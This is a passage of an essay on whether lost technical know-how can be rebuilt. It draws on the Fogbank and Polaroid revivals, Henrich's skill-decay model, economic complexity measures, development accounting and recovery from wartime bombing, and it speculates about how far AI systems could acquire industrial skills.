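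The early film was poor. Photographers had to shield each picture from the light as it left the camera, and colour pictures took much longer to develop than Polaroid's had. The film improved over the following years, and in 2017 the company's largest shareholder bought the Polaroid brand.

Much of this was possible because Kaps and Bosman acted within months, while the machines still stood and the staff still lived nearby. Their customers, the owners of old Polaroid cameras, also had no other film to use and would pay for film that only partly worked, whereas a navy won't accept an unreliable warhead.

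### Why skills decay

None of these cases explains why a skill should fade while people still practise it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a mechanism in 2004, using Tasmania as his example. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 inhabitants had one of the simplest toolkits on record. They no longer made bone tools, as their ancestors had, or ate scaled fish, although fish bones in older camps show that people once did.

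In Henrich's model everyone in a population of size N tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies fall short by an amount that depends on how hard the skill is, which he calls α. But copies vary, by an amount β, and now and then a learner does better than the model. The next generation then copies that person. The average level of skill changes each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

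Imperfect copying reduces skill, while picking the best of the group's attempts increases it. That gain grows slowly with the size of the group. If the population is too small, the loss exceeds the gain and the skill decays, even if nobody dies suddenly and everyone copies the best person available.

The population needed to keep a skill rises steeply with the skill's difficulty. Under the formula, it is about 1,700 people when α is 8 times β and about 4,600 when α is 9 times β. A group can therefore keep its easy skills while losing its hard ones.

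Many archaeologists don't accept that this happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the variety of tools hunter-gatherers make depends mostly on their environment, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for theirs. Giving up fish may have been sensible for people who could get seals and shellfish instead. Some of the missing items, such as boomerangs, may never have been in Tasmania. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the effect of population size depends heavily on the assumption that people copy the best performer, and largely disappears if they learn from their parents. Some evidence from elsewhere supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people and more outside contact had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. The mechanism seems plausible, but Tasmania is a weak example of it.

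If Henrich is right about the mechanism, it favours the reply to the objection in one way. Copies of a computer program are identical, so a skill that an AI system had fully acquired would not decay like this, however few copies were running. The difficulty is acquiring the skill, because written records can be incomplete. Fogbank's makers lost their skill because they stopped making it, not through bad copying, and their written record was missing a step they had never noticed.

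### What the recoveries had in common

Every modern team except the F-1's, whose engine nobody ordered, succeeded or had made good progress within about a decade, most of them much sooner. This is good evidence against the idea that a technology disappears forever when its experts retire. The evidence is biased, though, because people write about attempts to revive a product only when somebody cared enough to pay for one, and unpublicized failures in civilian industry are easy to miss.

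The teams in all these cases had more than documents to rely on, usually a working object or a person who had done the job before. The Fogbank team had a pilot plant and old warheads full of the original material. NASA had two engines to take apart, Raytheon had its retired workers, and Barrow could borrow designers from the only other country that would lend them. These objects and people were available because the loss was recent and everything around the lost capability was intact.

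The surrounding economy contributed even more. When the Impossible Project needed a new negative, companies in Europe knew how to coat film. NNSA could buy solvents, valves and laboratory instruments from catalogues, and its new staff arrived with chemistry degrees. Each team had to restore one missing capability and could rely on thousands that still worked, so the few years and few hundred million dollars these projects took are what a single repair requires. Adding up such figures would not give the cost of rebuilding an industry from scratch, because someone doing that could not order the other parts while working on the first.

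An AI system could plausibly have sped up Raytheon's redesign of the seeker electronics a great deal, because it was mostly engineering work. It might also have suspected the Fogbank impurity early, by comparing new samples with old ones, and saved much of the two years of trials. It could not have opened the Fogbank plant on schedule in March 2005, because the delays came from work such as installing weatherproof and earthquake-proof equipment after NNSA tightened the safety rules.

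## Know-how spread across networks of firms

The teams that revived Fogbank and instant film each lacked one capability and could get almost everything else from other firms. Ricardo Hausmann, an economist, and César Hidalgo, a physicist by training, built a theory of economic development around the capabilities that firms can get from each other. They think some countries are rich mainly because their people and firms hold many different productive skills. They also think they can use trade records to estimate how many skills a country has, even though they can't list them.

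### One person's share

In *The Atlas of Economic Complexity*, Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues (2011) call the amount of know-how that one person can hold a personbyte. No one can make a product that needs 100 personbytes alone. It takes a firm of at least 100 people who know different things, or a group of firms that trade with each other.

Their example is a shirt factory. Its manager can import cloth without needing anyone who understands looms, because the weavers have already used their know-how to make it. But the people who cut, sew and sell the shirts have to be nearby, and she cannot import a working port, clean water or a reliable electricity supply. Other organisations must provide these services locally, each with its own specialists.

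People don't learn to make watches in a place with no watch factories, and firms don't open watch factories there because there are no watchmakers to hire. Countries therefore tend to move into industries that mostly reuse skills they already have.

Wages offer some support for the idea that know-how is worth more when combined with other know-how. Frank Neffke (2019) studied the education of millions of Swedish workers and their colleagues. People earned more when they worked with colleagues whose training complemented their own, and less when they worked with colleagues whose training duplicated it.

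### Estimating skills from exports

Hausmann and colleagues compare countries to Scrabble players, with skills as letters and products as words. Players with many letters make many words, including long words that few others can make, so someone who sees only the words on the board can guess who holds the most letters.

The calculation starts with a table M that has a row for each country and a column for each product. An entry is 1 if the country has a comparative advantage in the product, meaning that the product's share of the country's exports is at least its share of world trade, and 0 otherwise. Soybeans made up 0.35 percent of world trade in 2010 and 7.8 percent of Brazil's exports, about 22 times as much, so Brazil gets a 1 for soybeans.

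The sum of a country's row is its diversity, the number of products it exports in this sense. The sum of a product's column is its ubiquity, the number of countries that export it. Either number can mislead on its own. Few countries export rough diamonds, but some that do, such as Botswana and Sierra Leone, export little else, so geology, rather than difficulty of production, explains their low ubiquity.

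Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009), in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, therefore use each number to correct the other. Write k(c,0) for the diversity of country c and k(p,0) for the ubiquity of product p. Each further round takes averages of the round before:

k(c,N) = [1 / k(c,0)] × Σₚ M(c,p) k(p,N−1)

k(p,N) = [1 / k(p,0)] × Σ꜀ M(c,p) k(c,N−1)

Suppose country A exports products 1, 2 and 3, country B exports 1 and 2, and country C exports only 1. The products' ubiquities are 3, 2 and 1, so the average ubiquity of A's products is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2. The countries that export product 1 have an average diversity of 2, compared with 2.5 for product 2 and 3 for product 3. Averaging these values over each country's products gives a corrected diversity, and repeating the two steps gives the last column of the table.

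| Country | Diversity | Average ubiquity of its products | Corrected diversity | Corrected again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.375 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.3125 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

In 2000 Malaysia and Pakistan each exported 104 products, but on average 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. The countries exporting Malaysia's products also had more diversified exports than those exporting Pakistan's. Hidalgo and Hausmann conclude that Malaysia had more capabilities than Pakistan.

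If the averaging continues, every country's score approaches the same value, here 2.33, and the differences between countries shrink towards zero, but the relative sizes of their gaps from that value remain. In the example, A starts 2/3 above 2.33, B 1/3 below it and C 4/3 below it, in the proportions 2, −1 and −4. Each correction divides all three gaps by four, so their proportions stay the same.

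Mathematicians call a pattern that a calculation only rescales an eigenvector, and the scaling factor, here 1/4, its eigenvalue. Hausmann and colleagues go straight to the eigenvector by combining the two averaging steps into one matrix:

W(c,d) = Σₚ M(c,p) M(d,p) / [k(c,0) k(p,0)]

The eigenvector of W with the largest eigenvalue gives every country the same score, so the Economic Complexity Index uses the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, A scores about 1.2, B scores 0 and C scores about −1.2. With real data, the proportions settle only after several rounds.

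Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, list the scores for 2024. Japan comes first, followed by Switzerland, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore, and Chad comes last of 146. The same calculation ranks products, with photographic plates and film at the top and cocoa beans at the bottom.

### Growth and the next industry

Hausmann and colleagues tested whether the index predicts growth in over 100 countries across three decades from 1978. A country's initial income, its growth in natural-resource exports and each decade's general conditions together explained 29 percent of the variation in growth per person. Adding the index raised this to 47 percent. A country one standard deviation more complex grew about 1.9 percentage points a year faster. Countries that were poor for their complexity tended to catch up, and Chacua and Hartog give China, Vietnam and Poland in the early 2000s as examples.

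A regression cannot establish the Atlas's claim that complexity drives prosperity, because good schools or honest courts might produce both complex exports and later growth. Chacua and Hartog note that the index often predicts growth better than measures of education or institutional quality do, but that could be because exports are easier to measure.

*The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) measures how close products are to each other to predict which industries a country will enter. The proximity of two products is the probability that a country exports one given that it exports the other, calculated in both directions and taking the smaller result. In the small example, two of the three countries that export product 1 also export product 2, so the proximity of products 1 and 2 is 2/3. Only one of the three exports product 3, so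 the proximity of products 1 and 3 is 1/3. Country C should therefore move into product 2 before product 3.

In real trade data, a country whose nearest existing export had a proximity of 0.1 to a new product had almost no chance of becoming a significant exporter of it within five years. At a proximity of 0.8, the chance was about 15 percent. Hidalgo and colleagues also simulated countries that could move only to products above a given proximity. With the threshold at 0.6, South Korea reached the densely connected machinery and chemicals in the middle of the network after four rounds. Chile spread very slowly at that threshold and not at all at 0.65.

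These figures describe the usual pace of countries in the late twentieth century, and they don't rule out a long jump made with unusual effort. They also don't show what the neighbouring industries share, which could be skills but could equally be machines, ports or a common supplier.

### Industries that arrive with workers

Studies of migration help separate skills from the other possibilities. Dany Bahar and Hillel Rapoport (2018) found that a 10 percent increase in immigration from countries that export a product was associated with a 2 percent increase in the likelihood that the host country would start exporting it within a decade. The effect is modest, because this is 2 percent of a small probability. Migrants also bring business contacts and knowledge of foreign customers, so skills may not explain all of it. Still, if blueprints were all a country needed, it is hard to see why immigration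 would predict which products it starts to export.

Eastern Germany adopted western Germany's laws and currency in 1990 and shared its language, and western firms and the government invested heavily there. Even so, the plants that brought a manufacturing industry to an eastern region for the first time recruited half of their experienced workers from the west (Hausmann and Neffke 2019). This suggests that new industries also needed know-how that workers brought with them.

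The German evidence shows what firms chose to do when western workers were available and willing to come. Training easterners from manuals might also have worked, but more slowly. The evidence also shows that the missing know-how could move within a few years once people brought it with them, which gives some support to the idea that newcomers can rebuild an industry.

### Doubts about the measure

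Hausmann and colleagues use export data because, as they acknowledge, no comparable record of production exists. The data leave out whatever a country makes only for itself. They also leave out services, which do not pass through customs, and things that can be sold only locally, such as construction and power supply. These omissions are awkward for the theory, because the shirt factory in its own example depends on such local services.

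Nobody observes the capabilities themselves. *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) argues that the story of capabilities combining into products is not properly connected to the mathematics. Hidalgo and Stojkoski try to supply that connection in *The Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025). In their model, an economy's output depends on whether it has the capabilities that each product requires, and the index rises with the economy's stock of capabilities, even when more than half of them are assigned at random. The index would therefore track capabilities if the world resembled the model. Hidalgo and Hausmann provide more direct evidence by showing that diversified countries export products that, in American data, employ people in a wider range of occupations.

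A group of physicists in Rome dispute the averaging. Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues (2017), in *Economic Complexity*, imagine one country that makes ten products with complexities from 1 to 10, and another that makes a single product of complexity 6. The averages are 5.5 and 6, so the country that can do only one thing wins. Their alternative, called Fitness, replaces the average with a sum and lets the weakest exporters largely determine a product's complexity:

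F(c) = Σₚ M(c,p) Q(p)

Q(p) = 1 / Σ꜀ [M(c,p) / F(c)]

F is a country's fitness and Q is a product's complexity. Using the diversities 3, 2 and 1 as a first guess at fitness gives the three products in the earlier example complexities of 0.55, 1.2 and 3. Product 1 has the lowest complexity because even country C can make it. Adding up the complexities of each country's products gives a fitness of 4.75 for A, 1.75 for B and 0.55 for C.

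Pietronero and colleagues calculated that the older index put Qatar 31st and China 42nd in 2015, while Fitness put China first and Qatar 118th. They invented Fitness and write heatedly, but the older index's ranking of Qatar above China is hard to defend. *Measuring economic complexity of countries and products* (2015), a separate comparison, also found that Fitness ranked countries and products better. Hidalgo and Stojkoski answer part of the criticism by arguing that the older index isn't a measure of diversity. In their model, the most capable economies specialise somewhat, as Singapore and Switzerland do.

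The choice between formulas matters a great deal to a finance minister in Qatar but less here, because both sides infer a country's abilities from its exports and agree that complex products come from places that can do many other things.

### Firms that the earthquake missed

A disaster can show how much a firm depends on its suppliers from one month to the next, because it removes some suppliers and leaves their customers' staff, machines and know-how untouched. The evidence above does not show this short-term dependence.

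On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the north-east coast of Japan's main island, causing a nuclear accident. One damaged factory, in Fukushima prefecture, was the only plant in the world that made a glittering pigment called Xirallic, so Ford told its dealers to stop ordering cars in one shade of black. The damage to a plant owned by the chip maker Renesas was more serious, because the plant made controllers that carmakers could not quickly get elsewhere. Renesas's customers sent workers to help repair the plant, which restarted production in June.

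Vasco Carvalho, Makoto Nirei, Yukiko Saito and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi (2021) traced the losses through the records of a Japanese credit-reporting agency, which list firms' suppliers and customers. They compared firms outside the disaster area that had a trading partner inside it with similar firms that had none. In the following year, sales growth was 3 to 4 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the area and about 3 points lower at firms with a customer there. Firms two or more links away had smaller losses. The four worst-hit prefectures produced less than 5 percent of Japan's output, but Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster reduced the country's growth that year by 0.47 percentage points.

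Christoph Boehm, Aaron Flaaen and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar (2019) found that the output of Japanese companies' American subsidiaries also fell, roughly in line with their imports, which suggests that the subsidiaries had almost no substitutes for Japanese parts in the short run.

The effect was only a few percentage points, even though the economy was supposedly interlocked. Most firms probably had stocks or other suppliers, and the owners of damaged plants could ask undamaged companies for help. The study therefore measures how well a network copes with losing a few members for a few months, and someone who had to do without the network would fare far worse.

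### Gains that pass down the chain

Long chains also have a benefit, which McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018) set out to measure in *How production networks amplify economic growth*. They calculate the average number of steps an industry's spending takes before it reaches a household as pay. This number is 1 plus the average of the same number for the industry's inputs, weighted by spending, with labour counted as zero.

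Suppose a quarry spends only on wages, so its number is 1, and a builder spends half on wages and half on stone, so its number is 1.5. If each becomes 1 percent more productive a year, the price of stone falls 1 percent a year relative to wages, and the price of building falls 1.5 percent because the builder gains from its own improvement and half of the quarry's.

McNerney and colleagues tested this on 35 industries in each of 40 countries from 1995 to 2009. Relative to wages, an industry's prices fell by an average of 1.06 percent a year because of its own improvements and 1.65 percent a year because its inputs became cheaper. The model implies that a country's growth equals its average productivity improvement multiplied by its average chain length. Chain length in 1995 correlated at 0.53 with later growth in output per hour. Over the period, chains averaged about 4.4 steps in China and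 about 2.5 in America, so by this arithmetic China would have grown 57 percent as fast with American chains.

In McNerney and colleagues' model, the same improvement in every firm adds up to more growth where firms buy more from each other. Their study doesn't prove that long supply chains cause growth, because industries also improved faster in countries with longer chains. They suggest that investment may both lengthen chains and speed up improvement.

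### An agent that knows every recipe

Acemoglu and Azar (2017), in *Endogenous Production Networks*, model an economy in which every firm knows every recipe and can enter any industry with the best technology. Each firm chooses the cheapest combination of suppliers. Economies can still end up with different networks, because taxes or unreliable contracts make some suppliers too expensive to use. Acemoglu and Azar want to explain the contrast between the American oil company Exxon, which had 65 suppliers in 20 sectors, and Venezuela's state oil company, which had 16 in nine sectors and none in software.

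An AI that knew every recipe would partly escape the personbyte limit. One language model already has textbook knowledge from far more occupations than any person could study, and its copies could divide up the work of engineers, buyers, schedulers and accountants. If its developers had built it to keep learning on the job, a copy that learned to run a dye works could in principle pass the skill to all the others. Each pioneer plant in eastern Germany had to recruit its own experienced workers, but an AI might need only one successful apprenticeship per skill. This is probably the best reason to expect know-how to spread faster among AI systems than among people. However, the AI would still have to learn in a working dye works, which someone else would own at first.

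We cannot tell from the index how much this would help. Hausmann and colleagues assume that a Scrabble player who has a letter has plenty of copies of it. That assumption fits a skill that a computer can store, but not a port, which can load only so many ships. Hidalgo and Stojkoski count skills, institutions and infrastructure alike as capabilities, so a low score for Chad does not separate missing capabilities that an AI could copy almost for free from those that somebody would have to build.

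A factory with the know-how and buildings it needs still depends on deliveries. The firms outside the earthquake zone kept their know-how, but they lost sales because parts didn't arrive or customers stopped buying. An AI that can pay for parts is as exposed as any other customer to suppliers who fail or refuse to sell.

An AI outside the network would have to replace its suppliers, and their suppliers too. According to Acemoglu and Azar, the average American industry pays almost 55 percent of its revenue to suppliers. If every supplier did the same, a firm and its first three layers of suppliers would account for about nine tenths of the value of its product. Replacing those layers might still not be enough, because a factory can depend on a part that adds little to the product's value. The controllers from the damaged Renesas plant were a tiny part of the price of a car, but carmakers had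 to stop production lines for lack of them.

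## Machines, productivity and recovery from destruction

Machines and buildings are the easiest part of a society's inheritance to count, so economists can estimate how much of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from rich countries having more of them. Wars provide another kind of evidence, because bombing sometimes destroys a city but leaves most of its people alive, and economists can use records to see how long the city took to recover.

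### Splitting the gap into factors

Development accounting compares countries in the same year and splits the difference in their output per worker into capital, skill and productivity. Hall and Jones (1999), in *Why Do Some Countries Produce So Much More Output per Worker*, assume that a country produces according to

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Y is the country's output, K is the value of its physical capital, and H is its human capital, which here means the number of workers adjusted for their schooling. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly one third in rich countries. A is productivity. Nobody can observe it, so Hall and Jones measure the other terms and solve the equation for A. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the measured amounts of capital and labour do not explain, is A^(1−α).

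Dividing by the number of workers and rearranging gives output per worker, y, as a product:

y = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × h × A

Here h is human capital per worker, and K/Y is the value of the capital stock in years of output. When α is one third, the capital term is the square root of K/Y.

Hall and Jones estimate h, human capital per worker, from wages. By their estimates, each of the first four years of school makes a worker about 13.4 percent more productive, each of the next four about 10.1 percent, and each later year about 6.8 percent. A worker with twelve years of school is therefore about 3.4 times as productive as a worker with none.

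In 1988 the average American worker produced more than 35 times as much as the average worker in Niger. Hall and Jones attribute a factor of 1.5 to capital, 3.1 to schooling and 7.7 to productivity, which multiply to about that total. The schooling factor is close to the gap between a worker who finished secondary school and one who never went to school. The capital factor is the square root of the ratio between the two countries' capital, measured in years of output, so by that measure the United States had 2.25 times as much capital as Niger.

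The factor of 1.5 for machines is so small partly because of a bookkeeping choice. By the same figures, an American worker had about 80 times as much capital as a worker in Niger (2.25 × 35.8). Hall and Jones attribute most of this gap to productivity, because a country that becomes more productive and keeps investing the same share of its income ends up with more capital. The right-hand column below redoes the calculation with capital per worker instead of K/Y, which attributes the effect of the whole gap to capital.

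| Source of the gap between the United States and Niger | Capital measured against output (Hall and Jones) | Capital measured per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Human capital | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Productivity | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Output per worker | about 35 | about 35 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of giving Niger American quantities of equipment overnight. Output per worker would rise 4.3 times, but American workers would still produce about eight times as much. The middle column shows the long-run effect of raising Niger's productivity to the American level while its investment rate stayed the same. Niger would become 7.7 times as rich and would buy the extra machines as it grew.

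Other countries show the same pattern as Niger. Between the five richest and the five poorest of the 127 countries, productivity contributed a factor of 8.3 to the gap in output per worker, schooling 2.2 and capital 1.8. The Soviet Union had more capital relative to output than the United States and respectable schooling, but less than half the productivity, and its workers produced 42 percent as much as American workers. Thirty-eight countries had more capital relative to output than the United States.

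### How firm the estimates are

Caselli's *Accounting for Cross-Country Income Differences* (2004) estimates how much output per worker would have differed across 94 countries in 1996 if each had kept its own capital and schooling but all had the same productivity. Canada, at the 90th percentile, produced 21 times as much per worker as Togo, at the 10th. With equal productivity, the ratio between those percentiles would have been 7. Capital per worker and schooling explained 39 percent of the variance in the logarithm of income. They explained only about 20 percent when capital was measured relative to output, as Hall and Jones prefer.

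Most of Caselli's attempts to overturn this result failed. Changing the rate at which machines wear out, the starting stocks of capital or the data on schooling barely moved the explained share. People in poor countries also work longer hours than people in rich ones, so counting hours would widen the productivity gap.

The result is much more sensitive to α, capital's share of income. If α is 40 percent rather than a third, the explained part of the variance rises to about half, and at 60 percent almost all of it is explained. *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) lets the capital share vary with a country's position in the income distribution, as it does in the data, instead of fixing it at one third everywhere. Caselli also found that capital and schooling could explain most of the gap if machines and skilled people are poor enough substitutes for each other.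 He thought this might be the most important open question in the field. Another doubt is about the quality of equipment, since a dollar's worth of machinery may do more in one country than in another.

Studies usually find that most of the gap comes from something other than machines, but this is not established. A safer claim is that extra machines alone would close only part of the gap.

### Why investors don't send machines to poor countries

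If workers in poor countries are short of machines, an extra machine there should be very profitable. In *Why Doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?*, Lucas (1990) calculated the return for India, where output per worker was about one fifteenth of the American level. If the two countries differed only in capital per worker, and capital's share of income were 0.4, the return on capital in India would be 58 times the American return (15^1.5), and nobody would invest in the United States.

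Investors did not behave like this, so the assumption that the countries differ only in machines must be wrong. Lucas adjusted for skill. If one American worker does the work of five Indian workers, the gap falls from fifteenfold to threefold, and the predicted return in India falls from 58 times the American one to about 5 times. He thought skilled people might also make those around them more productive, and that lenders might fear losing their money abroad.

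Later evidence mostly suggests that returns to capital are fairly similar in rich and poor countries. Caselli and Feyrer (2006), in *The Marginal Product of Capital*, found that an extra unit of capital earns about the same across countries. They attribute the shortage of capital in poor countries to a lack of the other inputs that make machines useful, to lower efficiency, and to the high price of machines relative to what they produce. *The Return to Capital in Capital-Scarce Countries*, however, finds from companies' accounts that extra capital does produce more where capital is scarce, but that investors' financial returns are roughly equal, perhaps because installing capital costs more there. Alfaro, Kalemli-Ozcan and Volosovych, in a paper that borrows Lucas's title, put most weight on weak institutions.

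All of these explanations treat the shortage of machines as largely a symptom. Investors can ship a loom anywhere, and they would ship more to poor countries if looms earned more there.

### What migrants take with them

Years of school are a crude measure of skill. A more direct approach is to compare migrants' pay before and after they move, because they bring their skills with them but leave behind their old country's machines, firms and laws.

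Hendricks and Schoellman (2018), in *Human Capital and Development Accounting*, compared what immigrants to the United States earned before and after moving. The average immigrant from a poor or middle-income country earned two to three times as much after the move, which is much less than the gap in output per worker between the countries. If Americans produce ten times as much per worker and a migrant's pay rises 2.5-fold, the move has closed about 40 percent of the gap, measured in logarithms so that factors add up. Hendricks and Schoellman therefore attribute 40 percent of income differences to the country and 60 percent to human capital. On the same scale, the schooling factor of 3.1 is only about a third of the gap between the United States and Niger.

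Schoellman and Hendricks put human capital's share between a half and two thirds when they account for the fact that workers with different levels of education are not interchangeable. Their 2014 paper relied on different evidence, immigrants' earnings, and attributed only 12 percent of the variation to the quality of labour. People who emigrate tend to be more skilled than those who stay, so immigrants' earnings are a poor guide to the skills of the average worker at home. Comparing the same person's earnings before and after migration removes much of this problem.

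Comparing migrants' wages before and after they move can overstate human capital's share of the income gap between rich and poor countries. An immigrant engineer who drives a taxi in Chicago earns less than her skills would justify, so her raise understates the gain from working in a richer country. But other evidence also suggests that schooling figures understate differences in skill. Wages rise less with experience in poor countries than in rich ones, which *Experience matters* (2012) attributes to workers learning less on the job. Paolo Martellini, Todd Schoellman and Jason Sockin estimated in 2024 that graduates of colleges in the richest countries have about 50 percent more human capital than graduates of colleges in the poorest.

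This means that people's knowledge and skills account for part of the unexplained gap. Migrants bring both the kind of knowledge that a language model gets from textbooks and the kind that people pick up at work.

### What is left in the residual

The economist Moses Abramovitz called the productivity residual a measure of our ignorance. Machinery does not explain it, to the extent that the capital figures are right. Published text cannot be the main explanation either, because engineers in Moscow and Bombay could read much the same journals as engineers in Boston, and productivity gaps remained.

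Text could still be important, because development accounting only explains differences between countries. Something that every country has drops out of the comparison, even if all of them would be far poorer without it. The apparently low value of text is also its value to people who are short of time, schooling and colleagues, and it might be worth more to a reader without those limits.

Several things probably contribute to the residual, including how people organise work. Gregory Clark found in 1987 that a New England cotton-mill worker in 1910 did as much work as nearly six workers in India, China, Japan or Greece, although mills around the world used similar machines. Clark didn't think management explained the difference. But Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2013 that when they gave free management consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants, productivity rose by 17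 percent in the first year.

Misallocation is another possible explanation. A country can have good machines and skilled workers and still waste them by keeping them in badly run firms with political connections. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated in 2009 that allocating capital and labour among factories as well as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. These gains are large but far too small to explain a factor of 7.7 on their own.

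Small failures may also compound. Charles Jones, of Hall and Jones, argued in a 2007 paper that a textile producer, like the shirt factory in the *Atlas*, needs many things at once, so a problem with any one of them holds back the rest. Inefficiency also passes down supply chains, as improvements do. If every firm in a country is half as productive as its foreign counterpart and spends half of its revenue on other firms' products, total output is about a quarter of the foreign level rather than a half.

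Institutions probably matter too, and Hall and Jones think they are the underlying cause of most of the rest. In a country with a lot of theft, some of what counts as capital is fences and security systems rather than factories.

Finally, some of the residual is measurement error. Puerto Rico was by far the most productive economy in Hall and Jones's estimates. American companies had moved factories there for the low taxes, and they probably exaggerated the value of what those factories produced.

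### Why countries recover quickly

In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill argued that countries devastated by an army often look much as before a few years later because people are always using up capital and producing it again. Most of what the enemy burned would have worn out soon anyway, and the inhabitants would have had to replace it. Recovery depends on whether enough of them survive and have enough to eat, because the survivors still have their skills, their land and probably the more durable buildings.

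Power stations and factories last for decades, so Mill's claim that people had produced most of England's wealth by value within the previous twelve months is not true of a modern economy. Suppose that a country's capital is worth three years of output and a war destroys half of it. With α at one third, output falls by only 21 percent, because people keep working with what they have left. If the country then invests 30 percent of its output, and 6 percent of its capital wears out each year, it regains its old capital stock in about eleven years. If it invests 20 percent, recovery takes more than thirty years. The speed of recovery therefore depends heavily on how much people will save, or on how much others will lend or give them.

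### Cities after the bombs

The bombing of Japan in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 cities and killed about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities, some of which had lost most of their buildings and others, such as Kyoto, very few. They used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of each city's wartime population decline caused by the bombing, then estimated how much of that loss the city had recovered by 1960.

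On average, Japanese cities that lost population to bombing in the Second World War fully recovered. A city that had shrunk by 10 percent relative to the others grew by about 10 percent more than they did after the war. Nagasaki was back on its pre-war path by about 1960, and Hiroshima by about 1975. In 2008 Davis and Weinstein studied 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, and found that a bombed city usually regained the same industries it had before, as well as its population.

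That makes it hard to believe that these cities owed their productivity to their buildings. But the return of population doesn't show that output recovered, and many of the people who returned were refugees who had left for the countryside. The study also compares cities with each other, so it can't show how much poorer the bombing made Japan as a whole.

Steven Brakman, Harry Garretsen and Marc Schramm (2004) found that West German cities tended to return towards their earlier growth paths after the Second World War, but East German cities did not. People in both had similar skills and had lived through the same war, so Brakman and colleagues think the different economic systems are the most likely reason. West Germany's rapid recovery also required less industrial rebuilding than its speed suggests. Bombs damaged housing and railways much more than machinery, and the historian Werner Abelshauser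 estimated that industry in the western zones had more capital in 1948 than in 1936.

In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011), Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland studied recovery in a far poorer country. The United States dropped about three times as much ordnance by weight in Indochina as it had in all of the Second World War, and nearly 70 percent of what it dropped on Vietnam fell on a tenth of the districts. They used military records of the bombing to compare 584 districts. Because armies may choose to bomb places that are already poor or rich, Miguel and Roland also used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border. Diplomats had drawn the border in 1954 for reasons unrelated to any district's prospects, and the heaviest bombing fell near it.

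By 2002, about 30 years after the bombing, heavily bombed districts in Vietnam were no poorer than others. They had similar consumption, electricity supply, literacy and population density. Some evidence suggests that their consumption was still somewhat lower in the early 1990s, so the recovery may have taken most of that time. The government also directed reconstruction money to the places that had suffered most, so the finding may not hold where bombed districts get no such help. Miguel and Roland note that the war may have made all of Vietnam poorer, which a comparison of districts would miss.

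### Losing buildings or losing scientists

None of these studies compares the loss of equipment with the loss of people. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Fabian Waldinger, 2016) does, using physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, roughly 15 percent of the total. Losses ranged from none to more than half of a department's staff. Between 1942 and 1945, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings completely and left others untouched. Waldinger followed the departments from 1926 to 1980 and measured what their scientists published and how often it was cited.

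In the short run, losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.05 for losing a tenth of its buildings. The bombed departments had caught up by about 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, almost fifty years after the dismissals. Losing leading scientists did the most damage, partly because good scientists want to work with other good scientists, so the departments that lost them made weaker appointments for decades.

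Science is an unusually favourable case for showing that people matter more than equipment, because a mathematician can work in a borrowed room but a steelworker can't make steel without a mill. Losing a tenth of the staff and losing a tenth of the buildings also don't cost the same. These departments fell behind other departments, but the knowledge mostly survived because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated in 2014 that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields of chemistry.

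### Machines without the people

Equipment looks like the form of culture that societies replace most reliably, at least while everything else is intact. This evidence weakens part of the objection that the culture we inherit is mostly not information, in particular the argument that a mind with all the world's text would be helpless mainly because it owned no factories.

Nagasaki's recovery gives less support to the idea that an AI system could quickly build its own industry, because the system would start in nearly the opposite position. The people of Nagasaki had lost their buildings but still had trained workers, suppliers in other cities, banks, courts and a government. The AI system would have an excellent library and much of what schools teach, but would have to get most of the rest from people who already had it. Even successful recoveries took ten to fifteen years or more, though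 people with limited savings did the work, and faster workers with more money might take less time.

The accounting may also understate the importance of machines in an economy with plenty of AI labour, because capital's modest share is measured in economies where skilled people are scarce. In Hall and Jones's equation, ten times as many equally skilled workers with the same machines produce only about 4.6 times as much, and a hundred times as many produce about 22 times as much. Real factories would probably do worse, since a second operator at the same lathe adds very little. With skilled work plentiful, machines would be the scarce input, and the time it takes to build them would matter much more than it did in Niger in 1988.

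Lucas's puzzle suggests that AI systems might get machines from investors. Investors keep their machines out of poor countries because the machines would not earn more there. If AI systems could run a plant unusually well, its owners would earn more, and investors who expected to keep the profits would have a reason to build more plants for the systems to run.

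## Soviet copying, espionage and purchased factories

For much of the twentieth century, the Soviet Union and its allies worked hard to get technology from richer countries, and their governments could order whole industries to use it. Sometimes they had only a finished product to study, sometimes they had documents, and sometimes they bought a complete factory and hired foreign engineers to start it up. Because these countries already had steel mills, physicists and millions of workers, the cases give some idea of how much a product, a set of documents or help from foreign engineers adds when the rest of an industrial society is in place.

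### A bomber taken to pieces

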